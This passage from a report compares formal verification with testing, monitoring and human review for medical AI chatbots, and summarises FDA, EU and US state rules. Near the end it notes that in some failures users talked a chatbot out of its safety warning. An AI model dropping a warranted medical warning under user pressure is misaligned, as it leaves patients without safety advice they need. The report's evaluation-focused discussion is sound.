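Other results are more encouraging. In *2 Minute Medicine*, Xi (2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately. Google tested a chatbot with 98 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. The chatbot's suggestions included the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

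Doctors watched all 98 Google conversations and never had to stop one on safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). With so few conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

### What regulators ask for

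No regulator or law considered here requires a formal proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. According to Hogan Lovells, as of late 2025 the FDA had not authorised a device based on generative AI for any clinical purpose.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and sets no requirements for evidence. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that its central idea is to assess these devices somewhat as society assesses doctors. The reason, according to MedTech Dive, is that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

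HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) lists the evidence under discussion. The pre-release evidence includes standard benchmarks, past patient data, simulated patients, review by independent clinicians, and trials in clinics where the software's output does not affect care. After release, makers might have to retest their systems periodically and have clinicians review samples of real answers. The required evidence would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

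Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA wants makers to evaluate the finished device and not just the model inside it. A proof about one classifier could therefore only be supporting evidence. The agency also asks how makers should detect and respond to changes in models they get from other companies. An update to another company's encoder could invalidate every box.

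An FDA presentation on AI therapy stressed "verification and validation methods", along with monitoring after release. In device regulation, verification means confirming with objective evidence that a product meets its specification. That evidence normally comes from tests, although a proof could contribute.

EU medical-device law applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, and requires a clinical evaluation. A general chatbot may not be covered. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. These systems must be suitably accurate and robust, and developers must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A measured miss rate fits this wording better than a proof about a box of inputs does. Amendments in 2026 postponed parts of the Act.

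US state laws on health chatbots mostly restrict what the chatbots may do or claim. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) lists Illinois among the states paying attention to AI in mental health. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy, though licensed professionals may use it for support tasks. California forbids AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Utah gives makers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if they meet certain conditions, including testing before release and regularly afterwards.

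### Proof, testing and human review

Advocates of verification and advocates of testing both recognise that nobody can try every possible conversation. *Beyond Red-Teaming* therefore argues that red-teaming cannot replace a proof. Casadio and colleagues add that because language models answer unpredictably, developers who need tight control over certain topics should handle those topics outside the model. Bean and colleagues, who favour testing with users, also call for more deterministic tools in high-risk settings.

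In RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*, Patel and Blumenthal argue that an assessment before release cannot capture how a tool will behave afterwards. They therefore propose training, evaluation and lifelong professional oversight modelled on those for human clinicians. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards is strong.

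Supporters of testing disagree about which tests to trust. *SIM-UT* recommends testing with simulated users as standard practice before release. Bean and colleagues want tests with a diverse group of real people, because they found that simulated patients did better than real ones and only weakly predicted their results. These positions are compatible if developers use simulations to find faults and real users to estimate how often failures occur. FDA scientists Garcia, Sidulova and Badano are also cautious about relying on benchmarks alone. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025), they stress that performance can vary in real clinical settings.

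For a medical chatbot today, the case for testing, monitoring and human review is stronger than the case for formal verification. A test of the whole system includes the encoder, the controlled answers and the later turns, while the proof covers only the classifier. Testing can also limit the overall miss rate, which the known proofs do not. If a filter catches all of 3,000 medical queries drawn at random from real traffic, its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In most of the failures with real or simulated users, people left out symptoms, ignored good advice or talked the chatbot out of its warning, and a verified filter does not cover these problems.

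The opposite advice about bleeding around the brain is an exception, because there similar messages should get the same answer, which is what robustness proofs are meant to check. A small classifier for emergencies, verified on boxes around many descriptions of each emergency, could reduce such inconsistencies. It would first need far more labelled emergencies than anyone has published for this purpose, and clinicians would have to check that each rewording still describes an emergency. Once the boxes exist, the proofs take only hours of computing, so there is little reason to omit them.

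Formal proof might be more useful in the controlled system behind the filter. Some symptom checkers ask structured questions instead of interpreting free text. Symptomate, for example, offers a structured questionnaire as well as a conversational version, and recommends one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* reports 116,890 completed sessions with the two versions over 28 weeks of 2025.

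In a structured questionnaire, each answer has a definite meaning, like the distances and speeds in an aircraft controller. A developer could therefore state a safety rule such as "if the user is struggling to breathe at rest, never recommend self-care". Thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion combinations of answers, and a solver could check the rule for all of them without trying each one. This would avoid the embedding gap, but doctors would still have to decide whether the rule is right, and users to answer truthfully.
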